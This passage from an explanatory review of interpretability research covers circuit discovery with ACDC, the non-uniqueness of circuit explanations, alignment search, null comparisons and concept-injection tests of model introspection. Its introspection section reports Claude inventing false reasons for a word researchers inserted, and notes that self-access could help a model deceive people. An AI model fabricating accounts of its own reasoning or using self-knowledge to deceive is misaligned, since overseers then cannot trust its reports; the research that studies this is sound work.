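Kadu and colleagues count how many such hidden terms there can be. If the output is a cubic polynomial in two numbers, one per site, it has 10 coefficients, and patching one site at a time can determine only 7 independent combinations of them. The other 3 (30%) remain undetermined. With five sites, the polynomial has 56 coefficients and single-site patching can determine 16 independent combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

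These percentages depend on strong idealisations, namely that each site holds one number, connections between sites are linear, and the output is a cubic function. They are also shares of the dimensions in a chosen family of formulas, so they don't mean that patching misses 30% of real mechanisms. The results differ for other kinds of connection. If B depends on A through a softmax, for example, no polynomial term can go completely undetected.

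In trained networks, Kadu and colleagues found that single-site patching gives weak evidence rather than none. They examined 185 runs of GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, each with two attention layers as the sites. Single-site patching could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic rules in every run. But in 171 of the runs, the kind of interaction their theory points to was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when they patched both sites together. They chose this analysis after inspecting the runs, so they label it post hoc.

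### Does a head's effect carry over?

Kadu and colleagues then tested directly whether the effect of a Name Mover changes when an S-Inhibition head does. Their test resembles the calculation of INT, but it concerns two particular heads instead of one head and the rest of the model. With invented logit differences:

| | Name Mover's output clean | Name Mover's output replaced |
|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition head's output clean | 4 | 3.5 |
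| S-Inhibition head's output replaced | 3 | 2.4 |

Replacing the Name Mover's output lowers the logit difference by 0.5 in the top row and by 0.6 in the bottom row. The contrast between the rows is (2.4 − 3) − (3.5 − 4) = −0.1, so in this example the effect is 20% larger in the bottom row. The contrast would be zero if the effect were the same in both rows. Ordinary single-site patching supplies only the top row, because patching the S-Inhibition head alone also changes the Name Mover's output from its clean value.

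They paired each of the four S-Inhibition heads with each of the three Name Movers on three prompts. Of the 36 runs, 31 finished without error and gave enough variation to analyse. In each of these, they tested 256 combinations of replacement outputs and compared the typical contrast (its root mean square) with the Name Mover's typical effect. The median ratio was 2.62%, so the effect carried over closely. Individual contrasts could be larger, and in the median run the largest was 17.4% of the typical effect.

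The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, then preregistered a replication with 24 new prompts from eight templates they had not used. The contrast met both of their criteria for being small in all eight templates. The first criterion was lenient, since its limit of 0.10 logits was more than ten times the contrast they had already seen. The second required the contrast to be below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect. That range was typically about 6.5 times the size of the typical effect, so the limit was roughly 6.5% of the typical effect.

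The replication also had to compare these pairs with pairs in which an early head with no known role replaced the S-Inhibition head. Most of the contrasts in the replacement pairs were too close to the computer's rounding error to measure reliably. Kadu and colleagues still call the whole carry-over result exploratory because their registered plan required every criterion to pass. The missing comparison matters most for the claim that this connection is special. The finding that the contrast is small depends on the other two criteria, and the replication supports it well.

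The result is consistent with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, such as the INT of −2.281 for 9.9, because the two experiments change different things. The INT compares two whole prompts, so almost every other component changes along with the head. Kadu and colleagues changed one S-Inhibition head at a time and fixed the Name Mover's output themselves. This excludes the main way S-Inhibition heads affect a Name Mover, which is by changing where it attends and therefore what it writes. Their test shows that the later computation nearly adds the two outputs, but not that the heads work independently. Replacing the outputs of all four S-Inhibition heads at once would show whether the Name Mover's effect stays about the same after a larger change.

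## Many different circuits for the same task

Wang and colleagues found the name circuit by hand, working backwards from the output one group of heads at a time. Programs can now run this kind of search, so researchers can repeat it many times and check whether they get the same circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task. Some shared little more than a third of their connections, but most did the task about equally well. Finding one circuit therefore doesn't show that it is the model's only mechanism for the task, or even that a second search would find the same circuit.

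### Searching for a circuit automatically

The search method, ACDC, comes from Conmy and colleagues (2023). It treats the model as a graph in which every attention head and MLP layer is a node. An edge connects two nodes if the second reads what the first wrote to the residual stream. Pythia-410m, one of a family of models with public weights and public training text, has about 80,000 edges. ACDC removes as many as it can:

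1. Run the model on a normal prompt and a corrupted one, and save the activations.
2. Pick an edge and send the corrupted activation along it. Measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.
3. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold, leave that edge corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
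4. Repeat for every edge. The edges that remain are the circuit.

(The formula in the paper compares the threshold with the total divergence. But the finished circuits diverge by 0.21 to 0.71, more than a hundred times the thresholds, so the rule must apply to the increase.)

Each decision ACDC makes affects the next, so small differences in the prompts can change which circuit it finds in the same model. Suppose edges a and b carry the same information and the threshold is 0.001. On one set of prompts, corrupting a raises the divergence by 0.0009, so ACDC removes it. Corrupting b would now destroy the answer, so ACDC keeps b. On another set, corrupting a raises the divergence by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps a and removes b.

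### The 75 circuits

In the copying task, a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should predict the target. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were in the training text. They used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. They ran ACDC on three independent sets of prompts for each of the five conditions, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

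In the four larger models, the circuits kept about 3% to 12% of the edges on average and at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Each of the 75 circuits did better than 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Corrupting only a circuit's own edges left the model with almost no accuracy.

To compare two circuits, the researchers divided the number of edges they share by the number of distinct edges in both, which gives 1 for identical circuits. They also tested each circuit on the words of the other conditions:

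| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own words (%) | Accuracy on other words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42 | 39 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92 | 90 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96 | 95 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93 | 90 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88 | 86 |

Circuits from different frequency bands overlap less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words are also bigger. But two circuits from the same band differ almost as much as two from different bands, and a circuit loses only 1 to 3 points of accuracy on other words. Someone who extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words would find hundreds of differences and could easily mistake these for different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues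 call this phantom specialization.

### Do the extra edges do anything special?

They then tried to measure what the differing edges contribute. They kept only the edges found in all five conditions, the universal core, added the edges specific to one band, and recorded the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band the edges came from

In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the edges' own band and by 73.3 on the other bands, an efficiency of 97%. In the other models, efficiency ranged from 81% to 96%. It should be much lower if the edges carried out a computation that only one band needs.

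This test probably did not isolate band-specific edges, which the paper defines as those found in only one condition. The paper reports elsewhere that such edges add negligible accuracy, yet in all five models the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. The added edges were therefore probably all those outside the core, including edges found in several conditions, which would be expected to help on other bands. If so, the test amounts to the comparison of whole circuits in the table. That comparison is good evidence by itself, so the main conclusion still holds.

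The universal core is too small to do the task well. In Pythia-1.4b, it retains only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions do much better, closing at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models. The universal core still contains most of the previous-token and induction heads used for copying, including every head in Pythia-1b that the researchers labelled an induction head.

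However, some of these circuits are only partly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. A single mechanism could still underlie both kinds of circuit, with rare words needing more of it. But testing a common-word circuit only on common words would not reveal that it fails on more than a quarter of rare-word prompts, nearly all of which the full model gets right.

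A circuit's advantage on its own band was small, at 1.6 to 2.9 points, but statistically significant in every model. The researchers suspect that their way of corrupting edges causes this advantage, since it vanished when they set activations to zero instead. However, zeroing reduced the three largest models to near chance, leaving hardly any accuracy to compare. When they used average activations, the advantage in those models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant. Some real specialisation is therefore still possible.

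They also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as it did for swaps within a band. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reported results come from the layer where swapping worked best, usually near the end of the network. By then the vector probably holds the answer itself, which would transfer regardless of how the model had computed it.

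#### A case with two real mechanisms

A method that never finds a difference in function would also produce these results. To rule this out, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, the two rules depended on different components. Removing attention heads from the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLP layers did the reverse.

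ACDC and the transfer tests detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −6%, so the extra edges for one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a complete separation in a small model, but a partial separation in a model trained on ordinary text is much harder to find.

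The main pattern also appeared in a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. A circuit's advantage on its own band was at most 1.9 points and statistically significant in only one model. Circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger than circuits for common words, and in four of the five models they now transferred worse.

### Scoring edges or scoring components

A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on what the researcher leaves intact. Suppose head A sends its output to B, C and D, but the circuit includes only the edge from A to B. Edge-level scoring keeps that edge and corrupts the other two. Source-level scoring keeps all three, because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit. Wang and colleagues did something similar to source-level scoring when they kept or removed whole heads.

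The universal core of Pythia-1.4b scores 85 points higher at source level than at edge level. In Pythia-70m, the difference is 22 points. A set of edges that can barely do the task can therefore score almost perfectly when the test lets information through hundreds of connections that ACDC had rejected.

The 85 points apply only to the core. Pythia-1.4b's complete circuits already average 88% at edge level, so source-level scoring could add at most 12 points. The problem is worst for small, incomplete circuits. Source-level scoring is still reasonable for claims about which heads matter, but a diagram of how they connect needs an edge-level test.

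### Counting every explanation of a small network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence narrows it down to one value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* likewise calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers have agreed on. Nobody can list every candidate explanation for a language model, so the study used networks small enough to search, such as an exclusive-or network with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

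The researchers tested every part of that network as a possible circuit by running it with the rest removed, and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations at every step. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. These are in addition to the 159 perfect mappings they found by starting from two candidate algorithms.

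Some of these explanations differ only slightly. For example, a perfect circuit with one unnecessary connection added counts as a second circuit. But the researchers had already excluded readings that merely swap the labels 0 and 1, and they report that choosing the sparsest circuit still leaves more than one.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that networks with less spare capacity allow fewer explanations. Large language models learn far more tasks but also have far more components, so we can't predict from these experiments how many explanations they allow. The 75 Pythia circuits show that the problem doesn't disappear in models with a billion parameters.

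### Distributed alignment search

The Pythia study started with a circuit and then examined what it did. Distributed alignment search instead starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. A concept may be spread over many neurons, so the method searches for directions in the activations rather than for individual neurons. On the name task, the algorithm might first determine whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and then use that order to choose between the names.

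1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions, *k*, that might hold the variable (here, the order of the names).
2. Multiply the layer's activation vector **h** by a rotation matrix *W*, which gives the same information in new coordinates, **z** = *W***h**.
3. Run the model on two prompts. Replace the first *k* coordinates of **z** from one prompt with those from the other, rotate back with *W*⁻¹, and let the model finish.
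4. Work out what the algorithm would output if its variable had been swapped in the same way. Adjust *W* to make the model's output match more often, and repeat over many pairs.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree. A high score is supposed to show that the network represents the variable and uses it as the algorithm does.

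A rotation can find only variables that lie along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if *W* may be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that a perfect match then exists between a network and any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
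- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The rough reason is that swapping some coordinates between two prompts usually creates a combination that no real prompt produces, and a sufficiently flexible function can map each such combination to an activation that makes the model give the algorithm's answer. This is possible because the activations identify the inputs and an activation exists for every answer. The function itself computes the algorithm's answer, and the network only reads it out.

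The proof doesn't show whether training can find such a function. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the name task by training a reversible neural network in place of the rotation. It reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. It also worked well on small trained models that can't do the task, a case the theorem doesn't cover because it assumes the model can. With rotations, accuracy on Pythia-410m came close to 100% only after the model was trained, and it roughly followed the model's own ability.

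Flexible functions did not always fit. In a simpler task, one candidate algorithm's score stayed near 50% even with the reversible network, apparently because that network was too small. In the name task, the score was low when the test prompts used names absent from training, apparently because the function had learned about particular names instead of their order.

This last result offers a practical defence and supports Wu and colleagues' demand for tests on new examples. But in principle a function could generalise well and still perform the computation itself. Restricting the search to rotations avoids the theorem, but assumes that the network stores the variable along straight directions. There is evidence that some concepts are not stored that way, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

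### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The scientists had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance.

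*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem in a more serious form. Its simplest example is a BERT model with random weights, which processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe could predict the review's sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, as with the salmon, but the probe succeeded for a different reason. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with bad reviews even though the network has learned nothing.

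The remedy is to compare the result with those from copies of the network with random weights. The p-value formula is the same as in the test by Rauba and colleagues, with random copies in place of shuffles, so 20 copies are enough to reach a value just below 0.05. The size of the difference matters too. If a probe scores 80% on the trained network and 70% on random ones, where guessing gives 50%, then training accounts for only 10 of the 30 points above chance.

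Other comparisons are useful besides random weights. Resetting a single layer tests whether that layer's training matters, and testing a partly trained model can show whether the result appears before the model learns the task. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could have fitted arbitrary labels. Most of these comparisons take little compute because they don't require training the network again.

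*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* rightly calls beating a random network a low bar. Passing this test shows that the method has found something that came from training, but several incompatible explanations may all pass. The paper distinguishes two reasons for this, which need different remedies.

Underspecification means that the evidence is too weak to choose between candidate explanations. It mainly affects probes and attribution scores, where many different rules fit the same data. The remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, such as only simple probes. The flexible functions that Sutter and colleagues use have much the same weakness, although they involve interventions.

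With overdetermination, the network really does have several ways to produce the behaviour, each of which would be enough alone. Here is a small example in the style of programs A and B:

```
Program C:   h = x;   k = x;   y = h or k
```

Suppose a program has two internal variables, h and k, and we test it on two inputs. It still gives the right output on both inputs if only one variable is set to 0, so the other variable looks like the complete mechanism. The two explanations, h alone and k alone, are equally simple, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one. The remedy is a richer intervention, such as setting both variables to 0. This breaks the program on input 1, which shows that it needs at least one of them.

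Corrupting a single Pythia circuit left almost no accuracy, so the models apparently have no complete second circuit outside the first. The circuits still look overdetermined, since other components can take over when one is missing, but the alternatives seem to be in the edges around the shared core. Bayat Makou and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the variation reflects spare routes in the model and how much comes from ACDC's instability. Removing the edges of several circuits, separately and together, would help distinguish the two.

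### Stating assumptions and measuring uncertainty

One proposed remedy, borrowed from econometrics, where it is routine, is for researchers to state the assumptions their causal conclusions depend on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what changes if an assumption fails. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the circuit includes every causal route, the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and the measured score captures the behaviour of interest.

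They sum up the problem as "Validation is not identification." A good score shows that a circuit passes a test, but not that other circuits would fail it. In an audit of ten well-known papers, they found no section that set out such assumptions, and eight fully or partly treated a good score as enough to identify the circuit.

The audit is weaker than the argument. One person coded the ten papers, which Lin and Liu had chosen deliberately. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they read only the titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether a paper had one. Lin and Liu also criticize Wang and colleagues for not addressing the concern about dormant routes, but Makelov and colleagues raised that concern a year after Wang and colleagues' paper. Wang and colleagues did test whether their circuit was complete, and reported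 that it sometimes wasn't. This is close to what the proposal asks for, and it showed later researchers where to look.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for three common expectations about circuits: that a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, that the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. Of the six published circuits they tested, those built into a model by hand met the expectations, while those found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Such tests can reject a bad circuit, but two different circuits can both pass.

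Even a single circuit's score is uncertain, because researchers measure it on a limited number of prompts and may stop when the result looks good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this by requiring the researcher to state which inputs and interventions the score averages over, and then calculating a margin of error. For a score between 0 and 1 and a number of runs, *n*, fixed in advance, a simple 95% margin is:

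margin = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2*n*)

With 2,000 runs, this gives a margin of 0.03. If the researcher may check the results at any time and stop early, the margin must be wider, and the simplest method gives 0.07. A method that accounts for how much the scores vary reduces it to about 0.005.

Asiaee applied this to denoising experiments on circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small. The more precise method needed 102 runs to certify that a circuit of 13 heads restores at least 90% of the behaviour on average, and 110 runs to certify the same for just three Name Mover heads. Both certificates are correct, but they can't be used to determine which heads make up the mechanism. The Name Movers can restore the answer because their saved activations already contain the earlier heads' results.

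The choice of intervention can matter more than the margin of error. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half the units in one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, then swapped some of the remaining units' values between images in both the reduced and the original network. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A certificate for the first test would mislead anyone who took it to cover the second. Asiaee states that the method estimates a chosen score and doesn't solve the identification problem.

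### Does an explanation have to be unique?

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that a unique explanation of a model's behaviour may be unnecessary if the available ones are useful for predicting or controlling it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a research programme along these lines in a 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team is shifting from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it can measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real goal. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought, and developing new ones only when these fail.

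Some findings have been useful even though nobody had shown them to be unique. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* mentions an attribution method from 2013 that helped its inventors build a leading image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for language models that aren't transformers. An engineer can use the idea of an induction head without knowing whether the original model also had another way to copy words.

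A practical test can also expose a bad explanation without settling which one is right. The flexible alignments on the name task fail on new names, and the Pythia-1.4b circuits found using common words do noticeably worse on rare ones. To catch these failures, the test has to include inputs unlike those used to find the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a benchmark of usefulness needs null comparisons and margins of error as much as any other test. Trying simple methods first meets part of this need, since a circuit that predicts failures no better than a prompt adds nothing useful.

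Critics worry more about what such tests leave out. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers must beat methods that ignore the network's internals, work survives if it improves the score, whether or not it produces any understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. These objections are reasons to fund some research without an immediate use, but they don't show that an explanation has to be unique.

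Uniqueness matters when the remaining explanations disagree about a case someone cares about. Programs A and B gave the same results on the first four tests, so either explanation was enough for anyone who needed only those results. But the programs differ when k comes out as 0 on input 1. A user can run that test on two small programs. With a language model, the user may not know which untested case would distinguish the explanations, or may be unable to create it before the model is in use. Success on other tasks then gives no reason to prefer the explanation that predicts safe behaviour over the one that predicts failure.

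## Asking models to notice changes to their own activations

If a model could report accurately on its own computation, its reports might help researchers choose between explanations that pass the same tests. But models learned from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can answer questions about their own thinking convincingly without any access to what is happening inside them. To check such an answer, a researcher has to know what was happening inside the model.

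In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025), who works at Anthropic, added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. They never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

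Lindsey calls this a limited, functional form of introspection. The term is contentious even when applied to humans. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some researchers think introspection is closely related to consciousness and others think it is an elaborate illusion. Most of the dispute about the experiment is over the narrower question of what causes a model to answer "yes" when someone has changed its activations.

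### Concept injection

The procedure is a form of steering:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and save the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the reply.
2. Do the same for other words and subtract their average. The result is the concept vector for "bread".
3. In a new conversation, explain that researchers can inject thoughts into the model's activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
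4. From just before the question until the end of the reply, add the concept vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream at the same layer.

The yes-or-no question in step 3 guards against accidental successes. Injecting "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model asked what it is thinking about may answer "bread" even if it detected nothing unusual. The forum post *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* calls this causal bypassing, because the intervention produces an accurate report without acting through the state being reported. Lindsey therefore counted a response as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept.

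The 20% is the rate at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Choosing the best of many settings tends to inflate the rate, but a reworded prompt gave a similar 18% in 50 trials. There were no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. That is far below 20%, so the reports clearly depended on the injection.

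Other parts of the reports may be invented. For example, Claude described one injected thought as "overly intense", which Lindsey had no way to check. Lindsey also warns that injection puts the model in a setting unlike training or normal use, so correctly reporting an injected thought doesn't show that Claude can report on the states behind its ordinary answers.

That ability would be useful for transparency. A chain of thought can leave out a hint that changed the answer, but a model with access to its own states might report the hint when asked. Lindsey adds that the same access might help a model deceive people.

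Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model's report can depend on its internal states and still be false. Lindsey inserted a random word such as "bread" into Claude's reply, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that reply, Claude more often claimed to have meant the word and made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the reply had no similar effect. Claude's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, but the claim that it had meant the word was false because Lindsey had inserted it.

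### A push towards "yes"

Injecting a concept vector might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Claude unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran a more sensitive version on a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the logit difference between "YES" and "NO" when they asked the model about an injected thought and when they asked it factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. With a strong injection in the first layer, the difference rose by 3.19 on the question about the injected thought and by 3.22 on the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes correlated at 0.999.

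Without this comparison, the model would have seemed very good at detecting injections. Hahami and colleagues first counted a detection as correct if the logit difference rose above its normal level, and by that measure the model was right 97.3% of the time at the strongest setting. But the normal level was −3.96, so a rise of 3.19 left the average at −0.77, which still favoured "NO". Injection in the middle and late layers pushed the answers slightly towards "NO", again by the same amount on both kinds of question. The bias therefore shifts answers to both kinds of question, and it favours "yes" only when the injection is in the early layers.

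The result doesn't show that Claude has the same bias, but it does reveal a weakness in a control that counts only answers. Suppose an injection adds 3 to the logit difference on every question (these numbers are invented):

| Question | Before | After | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −2 | 1 | yes |
| Can humans breathe underwater? | −8 | −5 | no |

Someone who counted answers would see a change only on the first question and might conclude that the effect was specific to introspection. A better control uses questions the model is unsure about, or compares the logits directly. *Introspection or entropy?*, another forum post, compared the logits on open models and concluded that these models don't meet its conditions for introspection.

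### Finding the altered sentence

Hahami and colleagues also designed tasks in which a bias towards answering "yes" can't help. In the localisation task, the researchers inject a vector into one of ten numbered sentences, and the model must give its number. They repeat this with the injection in each of the ten positions, so a preference for certain numbers can't raise the score. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second task, the researchers injected vectors at different strengths into two sentences, and the model identified the sentence with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time.

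Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after about layer 10 of the model's 32. Claude did best with injections about two thirds of the way through its layers, so the two studies may be measuring different abilities. Hahami and colleagues regard the abilities they found as partial introspection. The model can use information about where the disturbance is, but a very simple mechanism may be enough for this. For example, an attention head could solve the localisation task by responding to unusual activations and copying the number next to them.

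Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how easy that information is to find. They tested OLMo 3, whose developers published its weights at many stages of training, on a version of the task with nine sentences. At each stage, they injected a vector four times as long as a typical activation and compared the model's answer with a linear probe's prediction from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

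| Stage of the 32-billion-parameter model | Layer of injection | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, a probe could identify the location almost perfectly, while the model's own answers were still at chance (11.1%). Before any training, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. They also injected vectors into networks with random weights and left out the question about an altered sentence. A probe could still identify the sentence 21.5% of the time from a position 256 tokens after the list, compared with 10.9% without an injection.

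This null comparison shows that the architecture alone carries some trace of the injection to later positions. A trained model that gives the right number may only have learned to read that trace. That would be a skill, but a much narrower one than explaining why it gave a certain answer.

Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use the same trace as the probe. This could be tested directly by removing the directions the probe reads and checking whether the model's answers get worse. The comparison is also uneven, because the probe was trained on 288 labelled examples and the model had none.

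### A signal that the answer denies

Hahami and colleagues found that apparent detection disappeared under a better control. The opposite error is also possible, since a model may carry information about an injection and still answer "no". *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

Researchers injected a concept vector only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. The text of that first part was fixed in advance, so it contained no clue about the injection. Any information about it had to come from the activations saved for those earlier tokens.

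With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, a difference too small to notice by reading the answers. The researchers then applied the model's final matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers to get a next-word prediction from each. Injection made "yes" more likely from about layer 48 of 64, well after the layers that received the vector, but the probability dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

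Adding a document to the prompt made the model much more likely to say "yes" when there was an injection. The document explained how a transformer could use its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document in the prompt, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% otherwise. A failure under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to notice injections.

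#### Is the effect specific?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked unrelated questions. On those with obvious answers, the probability of "yes" barely changed, but this control has the weakness described above. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of about 4.4 logits. If the same shift applied to a question where "yes" started at one in a million, the probability would still be below 0.01%.

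The ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are more informative. A shift of 4.4 logits would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to nearly 99%, but the largest average increase was 8 percentage points. This is good evidence against a uniform push toward "yes", unless the model was sure of its individual answers and only their average was near 50%. On a group of questions based on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" shifted by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, it shifted more on these questions than on the questions about injection.

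Varying the prompt produced stranger results. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of question and document, and scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on trials with and without an injection:

- The accurate description of the injection, with the informative document, scored 70%.
- A false description, which told the model that researchers might have retrained its weights, scored 84% with the same document.
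- A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" scored 84% when the document was meaningless filler text.

A model that says it was retrained when someone has injected a vector is wrong about what happened, even though the experiment scores its answer as correct. The researchers acknowledge a different problem with the vague question. If the injected concept is still active, the model can truthfully say that a concept is salient without having detected the injection.

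The model could also often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the prompt that worked best for this task, it was nearly always right about "programming" but never about "cats" or "bread". Random noise couldn't produce this pattern, so the activations must have retained information about the concept. However, with the same prompt, the model was no better than chance at detecting that a concept had been injected. Retaining information about a concept and recognising that it was injected may therefore be separate abilities.

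The effect of the document isn't general either. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

### Two conditions for introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a test must meet two conditions before success counts as introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning the model's report must depend on its internal states in a way the input alone doesn't reveal. The second is second-order computation, meaning the model must base the report on a representation of its other representations, such as "my normal state was manipulated".

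In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a standard similar to the first condition. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation. The model's performance on the localisation task may not meet this standard, because the probe that Rubin and colleagues trained did better than the model. This depends on whether the third party may read activations and whether the computation used to train the probe counts.

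#### Labels that the input gives away

Singh and colleagues applied the first condition to a different kind of experiment, by Ji-An and colleagues (2025). In that experiment, a model reads sentences about everyday actions, some of them unethical, each with a label calculated from the model's own activations. It must then predict the label of a new sentence. If the label mostly tracks whether an action is unethical, anyone who understands the sentence can predict it, so success doesn't show that the model has access to its activations.

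To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before calculating a direction from the activations. The new labels still came from the activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would get by always guessing the more common label. For labels calculated without the ethical categories, a simple classifier that saw only the input vectors did about as well as, or better than, the model.

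They found the same in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), where models predicted how strongly they would favour a fact over a claim that contradicted it. Gemma-3-27B predicted its own tendency towards the true answer with 48% accuracy. A classifier given only the vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57%.

These controls show that the original successes don't require privileged access, but the models may still have it. An arbitrary direction in a space of thousands of dimensions may be too hard to learn from a few examples, even for a model that has access to its activations.

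#### Tampering or an odd prompt

Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text is the same with and without the vector. But in Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual in exactly the trials where someone changed the activations, so correct answers can't show whether the model is responding to the change or to the unusual state.

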